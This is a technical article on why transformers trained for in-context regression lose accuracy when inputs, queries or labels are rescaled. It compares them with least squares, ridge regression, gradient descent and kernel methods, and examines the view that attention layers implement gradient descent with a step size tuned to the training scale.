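# Why transformers lose accuracy when the scale of their inputs changes: evidence from in-context regression

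## In-context regression and the ways its scale can change

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to adapt to a task from examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations can usually translate another French word. This ability is hard to study with ordinary text, because the training data may already contain the task. Many researchers therefore use in-context regression, where each example pairs an input number with an output number and the network must predict the output for a new input. The experimenter knows the right answer exactly, and can compare the network with classical statistical methods that find it.

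The networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. On prompts like those from training, even small transformers come close to the best classical method. If the numbers in the prompt are three or ten times larger, the transformers' error often rises sharply, while the classical method stays as accurate.

### The prompt and the training procedure

The usual set-up comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* A prompt is a list

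(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_query)

in which each output yᵢ equals f(xᵢ) for one hidden function f. The last entry, the query, comes without an output, and the network must predict f(x_query). In the basic experiment f is linear: f(x) = wᵀx, where x and the weight vector w each hold 20 numbers, and wᵀx multiplies them entry by entry and sums the products. Every entry of x and w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

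Training starts from random weights and uses no text. For each prompt, the procedure draws a new w and new inputs, and the network predicts the output at every input from the pairs before it. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true output, averaged over positions. Garg and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, a total of 32 million different functions. Their network uses the design of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, vectors of 256 numbers and 9.5 million weights. To speed up training, they began with easy prompts (5 active coordinates, 11 pairs) and enlarged them every 2,000 steps until they reached 20 coordinates and 41 pairs. The weights stay fixed after training, so anything the network infers about a new w comes from a single pass over the prompt.

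Later studies vary this setup. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses 8-dimensional inputs and a 16-layer network. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, first posted 2025, revised 2026) keeps the 12-layer design but replaces the linear functions with polynomials in one variable, of degree 1 to 6, and draws inputs and coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. Recent work still uses a new function for each task, for example *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026).

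The effect of a change of scale depends on the choice of distribution. With uniform draws, the training support (the range of inputs and functions that could occur during training) is bounded, so no input above 1 ever appears. Normal draws are unbounded, but an input with 20 normal entries typically has a length of about 4.5, with little spread, so in practice training never produces an input as long as a tripled one, which has a length of about 13.

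### The parts of a transformer that matter for scale

A transformer first turns each prompt entry into a vector, its embedding:

h₀ = Wu + p

Here u is the entry (padded with zeros if it is an output), W is a learned matrix and p is a learned vector that marks the position in the list. If u doubles, Wu doubles but p stays the same.

Each layer then adds something to this vector. After L layers it is

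h_L = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L

where Δ₁ is what the first layer added, and so on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A large number in the embedding therefore travels all the way to the last layer unless some layer cancels it.

A layer consists of attention followed by a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so the prediction at the query depends on the examples through attention alone. In one attention head, the query's position supplies a query vector q (not the same thing as the query, which is an entry in the prompt). Every available position j supplies a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The head computes

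zⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d_h,  aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵣ),  output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

where d_h is the length of the vectors q and kⱼ. The middle step is the softmax. It makes the weights aⱼ positive with a sum of 1, so the output is a weighted average of the value vectors. Softmax responds to the size of the scores as well as to their order: scores of 1 and 2 give weights of 0.27 and 0.73, while scores of 3 and 6 give 0.05 and 0.95.

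Linear attention omits the softmax, so its output is Σⱼ (q·kⱼ)vⱼ, a polynomial in the inputs. Without normalization, tripling all the token vectors multiplies this output by 27, because each term is a product of three vectors that all triple. Theorists like linear attention because they can analyse it exactly. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one such layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) had earlier used the same name in *Transformers are RNNs* for a replacement for softmax that lets transformers process long sequences with less computation.

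The remaining part is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to make training faster and more stable:

LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of z, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If z grows tenfold, so do μ and σ, and the result hardly changes. RMSNorm, a variant that needs less computation, doesn't subtract the mean, and *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proves that it is also insensitive to the scale of z. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) writes out the GPT-2 design line by line. In that design, a LayerNorm precedes every attention step and every feed-forward step, and another, the final normalization, rescales the last vector before the network converts it into a prediction.

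LayerNorm doesn't make the whole network invariant to scale, because the vector it normalizes mixes parts that grow with the data and parts, such as p, that stay fixed. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that a two-layer stack of LayerNorm and attention easily learns to ignore scale on a classification task, with the bias in the input projection as the only source of error. It also reports that the residual stream of a full transformer adds a second source. A regression model shouldn't ignore scale anyway, because if all the outputs in a prompt triple, the prediction should triple too.

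### Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent

Least squares is the classical method that picks the linear function with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a vector y, its solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

and its prediction is ŵᵀx_query. When the outputs contain no noise and there are at least as many independent examples as coordinates, ŵ equals the true w. With fewer examples many weight vectors fit perfectly, and Garg and colleagues take the shortest of them as their benchmark.

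Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, λ times the squared length of w, which changes the solution to ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Setting λ = 0 gives least squares. The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, which helps when outputs are noisy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if the noise and the true weights follow normal distributions, ridge regression with a suitable λ computes the posterior mean. The posterior mean averages all possible weight vectors in proportion to their probability given the data.

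Gradient descent reaches the least-squares solution by repeated correction. It starts from a guess, often w = 0, and updates

w ← w − (η/k) Σᵢ (wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

The step size η sets how far each correction goes. A very small η makes progress slow, and a large one overshoots.

### Input scaling, query scaling and label scaling

The numbers in a prompt can be made larger in several ways. Input scaling multiplies every input, including the query, by a factor c, while the function stays the same. Query scaling multiplies only the query. Label scaling multiplies all the outputs, which for a linear function or a polynomial is the same as multiplying all its coefficients.

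Take f(x) = 2x with examples at −1, 1 and 2 and a query of 0.5. In one dimension the least-squares slope is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². With c = 3:

| Change | Example inputs | Example outputs | Query | Least-squares slope | Prediction | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 1, 2 | −2, 2, 4 | 0.5 | 12/6 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Input scaling | −3, 3, 6 | −6, 6, 12 | 1.5 | 108/54 = 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Query scaling | −1, 1, 2 | −2, 2, 4 | 1.5 | 12/6 = 2 | 3 | 3 |
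| Label scaling | −1, 1, 2 | −6, 6, 12 | 0.5 | 36/6 = 6 | 3 | 3 |

The right answer is 3 after every change, but the prompts are quite different. Query scaling leaves the examples unchanged. Label scaling leaves the inputs unchanged and makes the function steeper. Input scaling enlarges every number in the prompt, including the outputs, and for a curved function it also changes their pattern. For example, if f(x) = x², tripling the inputs makes the outputs nine times as large.

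Studies use other names for these changes. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) uses the terms "covariate scaling", which includes scaling the query, and "weight scaling", which is label scaling. In their main test, Naim and colleagues draw coefficients uniformly between −σ and σ instead of between −1 and 1. This is also label scaling, by a factor of σ, because each coefficient is equivalent to σ times a uniform draw between −1 and 1.

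Least squares passes all of these tests for any c, and a few lines of algebra show why. Suppose y = Xw. Input scaling turns X into cX and therefore y into cy, so the new solution is

(c²XᵀX)⁻¹ · cXᵀ · cy = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = ŵ

The estimate is unchanged, and the prediction ŵᵀ(c·x_query) grows by a factor of c, as the true output does. Query scaling doesn't change the examples, so ŵ again stays the same and the prediction grows by c. Under label scaling the solution is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(cy) = cŵ, which is the correct new weight vector. Polynomial regression is exact for a similar reason, since n + 1 distinct inputs determine a polynomial of degree n wherever they lie, though computing very large powers loses some precision. So on noise-free prompts with enough examples, rescaling makes the problem no harder. If a transformer loses accuracy there, the cause is its architecture or its training.

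The other two methods each contain a constant, so their accuracy depends on the scale of the inputs. In the example above, ridge regression with λ = 1 estimates a slope of 12/7, or about 1.7. With tripled inputs the estimate improves to 1.96, and with inputs a third of their original size it drops to 0.8. One step of gradient descent from w = 0 with η = 0.5 happens to give exactly the correct slope of 2. The same step on tripled inputs gives a slope of 18 and a prediction of 27 where the answer is 3. Getting the correct slope in one step would now require a step size of 1/18.

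Neither method has any trouble with label scaling, because both estimates are proportional to y (for gradient descent, provided it starts from zero). They share this property, scale equivariance, with least squares: multiplying the labels by a factor multiplies the prediction by the same factor. Naim and colleagues test transformers for it with the ratio

r(α) = mean |prediction with labels multiplied by α| / (α × mean |prediction with the original labels|)

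A scale-equivariant predictor has r(α) = 1, and a value below 1 means that predictions grow more slowly than the labels. Passing the test would not prove that a network does regression, because a method that averages the outputs of the nearest examples is also scale-equivariant, even though it fits a line poorly.

### Measuring the error

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction and y is the target. It is hard to interpret when targets grow, because the squared error grows even if the relative error stays the same. Predicting 0.9 for a target of 1 and predicting 9 for a target of 10 are both off by 10 percent, but the squared errors are 0.01 and 1. For degree-1 polynomials with coefficients between −σ and σ and inputs between −1 and 1, the mean squared target is 4σ²/9, so a program that always answers zero has an MSE of 0.44 at σ = 1 and 44 at σ =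 10. An MSE of 20 is therefore about 45 times that of always answering zero at σ = 1, but less than half of it at σ = 10.

The normalized error, NMSE, corrects for this by dividing the MSE by the mean squared target, so that always predicting zero scores 1. It is best read alongside the MSE because it can also mislead. A network that misses every target by the same absolute amount appears to improve as the targets grow. If a network's output cannot exceed some limit, its NMSE levels off near 1 while its absolute error keeps growing.

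Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by the dimension, 20, which equals the mean squared target at the training scale. They keep the same divisor when they rescale the prompts, so always predicting zero would score 9 on their measure if the inputs or weights were three times as large. Dividing their figures by the square of the scale factor, c², converts them to NMSE.

### Two standards of success

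Garg and colleagues count a model as successful if its average error is small over prompts drawn from a given pair of distributions, one for inputs and one for functions. When these are the training distributions, this is matched-distribution accuracy. Naim and colleagues use a stricter version, which requires the error to stay below a tolerance ε for every function, set of examples and query that the training distributions can produce. The requirement applies once there are enough examples to determine the function (n + 1 for a polynomial of degree n).

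Their second standard, distribution-independent in-context learning, requires the error to stay below ε for every function in the class, every query in the function's domain and every set of examples that determines the function. Unlike the first, it does not refer to training. Least squares meets this standard for linear functions, and a network that had learned a general method of regression should meet it too.

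But the second standard is extremely demanding if taken literally. A network that estimated a slope of 2.001 instead of 2 would be off by only 0.001 at x = 1, but by 1 at x = 1,000, and would fail. Any method with a rounding error, including least squares on an ordinary computer, would also fail over an unbounded domain. Failure alone is therefore weak evidence about what a transformer has learned. The smallest change of scale that causes trouble, and how steeply the error rises from there, are more informative.

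## How much accuracy is lost when the numbers grow or shrink

### Scaled inputs and weights in 20 dimensions

Garg and colleagues made the first measurements in 2022, with the 20-dimensional network described above. They multiplied either all the inputs in a prompt or the weight vector w by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3. Multiplying w scales the labels by the same factor. The figures below are for predictions from 40 examples, twice as many as least squares needs to find w exactly.

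The error was 0.0006 at the training scale. The evaluation code that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues released in 2022 as *in context learning* doesn't adjust errors for the size of the targets, so the table also gives the NMSE, the error divided by c².

| Factor c | Score for always answering zero | Error, inputs scaled | NMSE, inputs scaled | Error, weights scaled | NMSE, weights scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
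| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.0012 | 0.011 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.0008 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.064 | 0.0278 | 0.003 |

Tripling the inputs multiplies the NMSE by about 100. The square root of the NMSE, which compares a typical error with a typical target, rises from 2 percent at the training scale to 25 percent with tripled inputs. The network is then much worse than least squares, but it still gets most of the answer right.

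Shrinking the inputs reduces accuracy more than enlarging them by the same factor. Halving them increases the error nearly as much as tripling them, and at a third of their original size the network does worse than a program that always answers zero. Predictions that are merely too close to zero can't produce an NMSE above 1, so the network must be overshooting or making errors unrelated to the target. The NMSE at this scale depends on how the published numbers are converted, though. If Garg and colleagues had already divided them by the size of the targets, the NMSE would be 0.30, still 500 times the value at the training scale.

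The difference between scaling the inputs and scaling the weights doesn't depend on the conversion, because both multiply the targets by c. Scaling the inputs produces 16 to 250 times as much error as scaling the weights by the same factor. Doubling the weights makes the NMSE slightly lower than at the training scale.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) derives a similar asymmetry for a single layer of linear attention. The trained layer tolerates changes in the functions and the distribution of the query, but not in the distribution of the inputs as a whole. Von Oswald and colleagues also varied the scale of the inputs and of the weights to test whether their networks fail in the same way as gradient descent.

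Garg and colleagues also report that their network still performs well when the query comes from a different distribution than the examples. In the tests their code defines for this, the query has different signs from the examples, lies at right angles to them, or repeats one of them. None of these changes makes the query unusually long, so the result does not show that the network is robust to query scaling.

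### Polynomials with larger coefficients

Naim and colleagues tested label scaling over a wider range, using a separate network for each polynomial degree from 1 to 6. At test time they kept the inputs between −1 and 1, as in training, but drew the coefficients from the range −σ to σ, for whole numbers σ from 1 to 10.

The test for each σ used 100 sampled functions, with 64 prompts of 41 points for each function, and was repeated with five random seeds. The score averages over all prompt positions except the first n + 1, where a polynomial of degree n is not yet determined.

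| σ | MSE, degree 1 | NMSE, degree 1 | MSE, degree 3 | NMSE, degree 3 | MSE, degree 6 | NMSE, degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.00018 | 0.00025 | 0.0009 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.24 | 4.4 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 10.4 | 0.52 | 10.8 | 0.39 | 14.7 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 27.1 | 0.65 | 29.0 | 0.53 | 37.7 | 0.60 |

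For degree 1, the MSE at σ = 10 is three million times its value at σ = 1. Larger targets account for a factor of 100, so the NMSE, which adjusts for target size, rises by a factor of about 30,000. The NMSE stays below 1 for every degree and every σ, so the predictions are still better than always predicting zero.

The curves for the six degrees are similar outside the training range. At σ = 1 the NMSE for degree 6 is about 100 times that for degree 1, but at σ = 3 all six values lie between 0.06 and 0.15. Naim and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks are not running a standard regression algorithm, whose errors should depend on how hard each problem is.

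The argument has some force, but the six tasks are more similar than they seem. When inputs lie between −1 and 1, high powers contribute little to the output, and going from degree 1 to degree 6 raises the mean squared target by less than half. Networks with the same design might fail in similar ways simply because their targets are similar. The five seeds vary only the test data, and only one network was trained per degree, so these figures don't show how much the result would change between training runs.

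### The comparison with kernel methods

Some researchers have proposed that transformers predict by comparing the query with each example, as kernel methods do. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Nadaraya–Watson regression, the simplest of these methods, predicts a weighted average of the example outputs, with more weight on examples similar to the query:

ŷ = Σⱼ k(x_query, xⱼ) yⱼ / Σⱼ k(x_query, xⱼ)

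Kernel ridge regression instead fits a combination of kernel functions to the examples, with a penalty that keeps the fit smooth. Naim and colleagues gave both methods the same degree-1 prompts as the transformer. They ran both with a bell-shaped kernel (RBF), and ridge regression also with a polynomial kernel. They fixed all settings beforehand. The table shows the MSE.

| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
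|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Nadaraya–Watson, RBF | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Kernel ridge, RBF | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.230 |
| Kernel ridge, polynomial | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00021 | 0.00067 | 0.0023 |

The transformer is the most accurate of the four at σ = 1 and the least accurate from σ = 3 onwards. Nadaraya–Watson regression, a crude method that can't fit a straight line properly, has 2,500 times the transformer's error at the training scale but only a tenth of the transformer's error at σ = 10.

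Naim and colleagues describe the kernel methods as degrading smoothly. In relative terms, they hardly degrade at all. Each of them predicts a weighted sum of the example outputs,

ŷ = Σⱼ sⱼ yⱼ

where the weights sⱼ depend only on the inputs. If all outputs grow by a factor of σ, the prediction and its error do too, and the MSE grows by σ². The table fits this rule: between σ = 1 and σ = 10, the three kernel errors grow by factors of 105 to 120, close to the expected 100. The NMSE of Nadaraya–Watson regression stays between about 5 and 7 percent throughout.

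The comparison therefore tests for scale equivariance, which the kernel methods have by construction. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero are scale-equivariant too, so the transformer's failure rules them out along with the kernels in the table. The network can't be computing any of these methods exactly at large σ, though it may still approximate one of them within the training range.

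### A nonlinear task with ten inputs

To find out whether the problem is peculiar to polynomials in one variable, Naim and colleagues also trained a transformer on a harder task. They modelled it on the training data of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions for small tables. Each input holds 10 numbers between −1 and 1, and the hidden function is a small random neural network with 100 units:

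f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, uⱼᵀx)

At the training scale, the NMSE was 0.229, so a typical error was almost half as large as a typical target. Multiplying all targets by larger factors raised the NMSE gradually, to 0.792 at a factor of 10. Enlarging the inputs raised it faster, to 0.768 at a factor of 3, and beyond that it stayed close to the NMSE of always answering zero.

The form of f makes these two tests easy to compare. Since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c, tripling the inputs triples the outputs. Prompts with tripled inputs and prompts with tripled targets therefore contain the same output numbers and differ only in their inputs, so the extra error under input scaling must come from the size of the inputs. Garg and colleagues also found that accuracy was much more sensitive to the scale of the inputs than to the scale of the weights.

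The experiment provides weaker evidence than the polynomial tests, because f has 1,100 adjustable numbers and no method could recover it exactly from 100 examples. Naim and colleagues don't report how a classical method would have done on the same prompts, and they used only one trained network and five test draws.

Naim and colleagues measured how the same network's predictions change as the query grows. For each of 20 functions, they kept 40 examples inside the training range and moved only the query outwards, along each of the ten coordinate axes in both directions. The predictions varied a good deal near the training range and then settled at finite limits, or boundary values, that differed by direction. The true output keeps growing in proportion to the query, so the relative error must approach 100 percent.

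### Is the loss a cliff?

Naim and colleagues call the rise in error a "cliff-shaped collapse", which implies that it is sudden. A sudden failure at one particular scale would suggest a specific cause there, such as a hard limit on the output, while a steady decline in accuracy would fit better with an approximation that gets worse further from the training data.

For degree 1, the typical error relative to a typical target (again the square root of the NMSE) changes as follows:

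| σ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical relative error | 0.5% | 14% | 39% | 61% | 72% | 81% |

The largest proportional increase in typical error, about thirtyfold, comes between σ = 1 and σ = 2. By σ = 2, answers are no longer accurate to 1 percent. If rough answers are enough, accuracy declines fairly evenly, and the decline slows as σ grows. The raw MSE doesn't show this slowing. "Cliff" therefore fairly describes the loss of precision, but is misleading for the more gradual loss of useful information.

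The averages don't show how suddenly the network fails on an individual function. The coefficients at a given σ range from near zero up to σ, so each average mixes functions inside the training range with functions outside it. At σ = 2, a quarter of the linear functions still have both coefficients inside the training range, compared with a ninth at σ = 3 and a hundredth at σ = 10. Even if the network failed abruptly on each function that crossed some limit, this mixing would smooth out the curve. The tests also include no values between σ = 1 and σ = 2, where the curve is steepest.

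One smaller experiment does suggest an abrupt failure. Naim and colleagues trained a network on linear functions with inputs between 0 and 1, then moved the inputs step by step out of that range while keeping the function f(x) = 1.5x + 1.5. The predictions broke down as soon as the inputs left the training range. In a related test, the error also rose sharply for inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in absolute value than those from training, so large numbers are not the only cause of the failure.

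### Two different results for label scaling

Tripling the weights barely harmed the network of Garg and colleagues, which had an NMSE of 0.003, but the degree-1 network of Naim and colleagues had an NMSE of 0.15, about 50 times as much. An experiment that shares features with both helps to explain the gap. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained transformers on functions of one input, f(x) = ax + b, as in the later polynomial work. They drew a, b and x from a normal distribution with variance 1, as Garg and colleagues did, and then increased the standard deviation of a and b to σ.

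They also report the error of always answering zero on the same test functions, so their results convert directly to NMSE. The figures below are for networks with 12 layers and 8 heads.

| Training data | Label scale 2 | Label scale 3 | Label scale 5 | Label scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 20 inputs | 0.0004 | 0.003 | not measured | not measured |
| Normal, 1 input | below 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
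| Uniform, 1 input | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Part of the conflict comes from the range of factors tested. Garg and colleagues stopped at 3, where the one-input network trained on normal data also does well, with an NMSE of 0.016. At a factor of 10, that network has lost much of its accuracy, with an MSE of 73.5, compared with 4.0 for averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples.

Larger networks stay accurate at larger factors, but they still lose accuracy eventually. At a factor of 3, the NMSE is 0.27 for a network with one layer and one head, and 0.01 for a network with 18 layers. At a factor of 10, the NMSE rises to 0.77 and 0.32, respectively.

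The mathematical analysis of linear attention predicts that a change in the functions should not reduce accuracy, but Naim, Fouilhé and Asher point out that their softmax transformers don't share this robustness.

The shape of the training distribution also seems to matter. The two one-input networks have the same number of layers, heads and training steps and the same width, yet at a factor of 3 their errors differ about tenfold. This may be because normal draws occasionally produce steep functions. Roughly one in 370 has a slope above 3 or below −3, whereas uniform draws never produce a slope above 1.

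This reason applies less well in 20 dimensions, where a tripled weight vector is as far outside the training data as a tripled input. Yet the 20-dimensional network has the smallest error in the table. About one training prompt in ten contains an output three times as large as a typical one. Perhaps the network learns enough from these occasional large outputs, even though no training prompt is full of them.

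None of these studies isolates the effect of dimension. That would require training networks on linear functions with 1, 5, 10 and 20 inputs, with all other settings identical. The number of inputs also changes the typical size of the labels, which is about 4.5 with 20 normal inputs, 1.4 with one normal input and 0.7 with one uniform input. The size of the fixed position vector p relative to the data therefore differs in each case. The one-input functions also have an intercept b, which the 20-dimensional functions lack.

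The studies also differ in scoring. Garg and colleagues' figures are for predictions from 40 examples, while both one-input studies average over prompts with 2 to 40 examples. Very short prompts may account for part of the error in the one-input studies, and separate scores for each number of examples would show how much.

The one-input studies also leave small labels untested, since both only enlarge the coefficients. Shrinking them would be a different kind of test for a network trained on uniform draws, because all smaller coefficients already lie within its training range. But for the 20-dimensional network, a shrunken weight vector is as unlike the training data as an enlarged one.

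The missing entries in the first row of the table would be the easiest to fill, because they require no new training. Garg and colleagues released their trained networks and evaluation code, which tests scale factors of 0.333, 0.5, 2 and 3. Adding 5 and 10 would show whether the 20-dimensional network eventually fails under label scaling too.

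## First view: the model runs a real learning algorithm with constants tuned to one scale

Like the transformer of Garg and colleagues, gradient descent copes with larger labels but fails on larger inputs, because its step size suits only one scale of input. The transformer may therefore run a real learning algorithm, using a step size stored in its weights that suits the inputs it was trained on. If so, its failure at other scales is not evidence against the algorithm, because textbook gradient descent with the wrong step size fails in a similar way.

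### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on n examples gives w = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query is then

ŷ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query)

Each term multiplies a label by the dot product of two inputs. Linear attention computes Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ, which has the same form, so von Oswald and colleagues only had to choose suitable matrices. They put each example into a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the query into a token (x_query, 0). The key and query matrices copy the input part of each token, so q·kᵢ equals xᵢ·x_query. The value matrix copies the labels and flips their sign, and a last matrix multiplies the sum by η/n. The layer adds the result to the query token's empty label slot, which then holds −ŷ. Flipping the sign gives the prediction.

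The minus sign matters for the example tokens, where the same operation turns each label yᵢ into yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ, the part the first step left unexplained. A second layer with the same weights can then take the next step, so a stack of such layers runs one step of gradient descent per layer.

In the earlier example, f(x) = 2x, the examples are at −1, 1 and 2, the query is 0.5 and η = 0.5. The dot products with the query are −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying them by the labels −2, 2 and 4 gives 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 6. Multiplying that sum by η/n = 1/6 gives the correct answer, 1. Tripling the inputs makes each term 27 times as large, and nothing in the layer measures the size of the inputs and reduces the step to compensate.

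Garg and colleagues' prompts put inputs and labels in separate positions, so a network must first bring each pair together. Von Oswald and colleagues show that an attention layer can do this by copying. When they trained a two-layer network on such prompts, its error matched that of one gradient step, not two, which suggests that the first layer was used for copying. That layer needed softmax; they could not train the network with linear attention alone.

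### The best step size for one scale

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, work out which step size is best. They assume that the entries of the inputs and of w are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the layer must output w itself. They prove that the best a single linear-attention layer can then do is one step of gradient descent with

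η = n/(n + d + 1)

where d is the number of coordinates. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* arrives at the same constant for a layer that predicts the query's label. It also proves that training reaches this solution from a suitable starting point, if the updates are infinitely small and the supply of prompts is unlimited. The constant is below 1 because a finite sample of inputs is uneven, and a full step would overshoot in the directions where the inputs happen to vary most.

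The proof by Huang and colleagues contains a formula for the error that remains after this step. With the inputs multiplied by c, and the error divided by the size of the target, it becomes

NMSE = 1 − 2ηc² + η²c⁴(n + d + 1)/n = 1 − 2ηc² + ηc⁴

The second form follows from inserting the learned step size. For 20 coordinates and 40 examples, as in the measurements of Garg and colleagues, η is 40/61, or about 0.656:

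| Input scale c | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMSE after one step | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 6.2 | 42 |

The error is lowest at the training scale. Once c² exceeds 2, when inputs are about 1.4 times their training size, the layer does worse than always answering zero, for any n and d. Shrinking the inputs does less damage, because the step becomes too short and the NMSE rises towards 1 without passing it.

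Adding examples to each prompt makes the layer more accurate at its training scale but less accurate on much larger inputs. If both training and test prompts become very long, η approaches 1 and the error at the training scale disappears, but the NMSE at c = 3 rises from 42 to 64.

At the training scale, one step of gradient descent also leaves a third of the squared error, while the 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues leaves 0.06 percent. If that network uses gradient descent, it must take several steps or use an improved version.

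### Several steps and the scales they tolerate

The effect of repeated steps is easiest to see with a single input coordinate. If the average squared input in the prompt is c², each step multiplies the remaining error in w by 1 − ηc². After t steps, the estimate is off by a fraction (1 − ηc²)ᵗ of the true w. For η = 0.5 and t = 12, one step for each layer of the usual network, the size of this fraction is:

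| Input scale c | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining error as a fraction of w | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 1 | 3.4 million |

The NMSE is the square of these values. At c = 2, each step overshoots the true w by exactly the current error, so the estimate alternates between zero and twice the true w. At c = 3, each step makes the error 3.5 times as large. Gradient descent converges only if ηc² is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each extra step increases the error.

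Huang and colleagues prove a version of this limit for a model that learned its procedure through training. Their linear-attention layer appends an estimate of w to the prompt and uses it to compute a better one. This is a simple form of chain of thought, in which a model produces intermediate results before its answer. The training data contain sequences of gradient steps with a fixed η between 0.1 and 0.9.

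The theorem concerns test inputs with a new covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues are the variances along its main directions. With enough examples (roughly in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors) and a number of steps that grows like log d, the trained model recovers w almost exactly if every eigenvalue λ of Σ satisfies

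δ/η ≤ λ ≤ (2 − δ)/η

for some fixed δ above zero. Input scaling turns variances of 1 into c², so the upper limit is essentially the one from the single-coordinate example. For η = 0.4, the value in their experiments, it lies just below c = 2.24. Doubled inputs are safe and tripled inputs are not.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a general iterative algorithm. That is fair, because a model whose method works for any w and a range of covariances has learned more than its training examples. But the stored step size sets the limits of that range. Unlike inputs that are too large, inputs that are too small only slow the method down, and this model can compensate by writing more steps than it did in training. An ordinary transformer can't do this because its number of layers is fixed.

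### Evidence from trained layers

The theory shows that gradient descent is possible and, for one layer, optimal. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether trained networks use it. Their prompts held 10 examples with 10-dimensional inputs, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For comparison, they ran one step of gradient descent with a step size tuned on 10,000 tasks.

The trained layer and the gradient step gave nearly identical predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in the query. Their weights also matched, apart from rescalings that leave the output unchanged, such as doubling one matrix and halving another. After correcting for this, von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the averaged layer had the same error as both. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar predictions are, because averaging the weights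 of two unrelated mechanisms would usually produce a layer that performs badly.

They then changed the scale at test time, either by drawing the inputs between −α and α or by multiplying w by α. The trained layer, the gradient step and the averaged layer followed the same error curve in both tests. So when the input range changed, the layer lost as much accuracy as gradient descent with a fixed step size would. This is the most direct support for the first view.

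In another test, the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged, even at the training scale. Multiplying every update by 0.75 stopped the divergence. The learned step size therefore suits a particular number of steps as well as a particular scale.

Deeper networks do better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues explain most of the difference with a variant called GD++, which also changes the inputs between steps:

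x ← (I − γXᵀX)x

GD++ shrinks the inputs in the directions where they vary most, so that later steps make more even progress. But its constant γ is also tied to the scale of the inputs, and would have to fall by a factor of c² when they grow by a factor of c. The researchers fitted a separate η and γ for each layer of a five-layer network. The network and GD++ again responded similarly to rescaling, though the match was weaker far from the training range.

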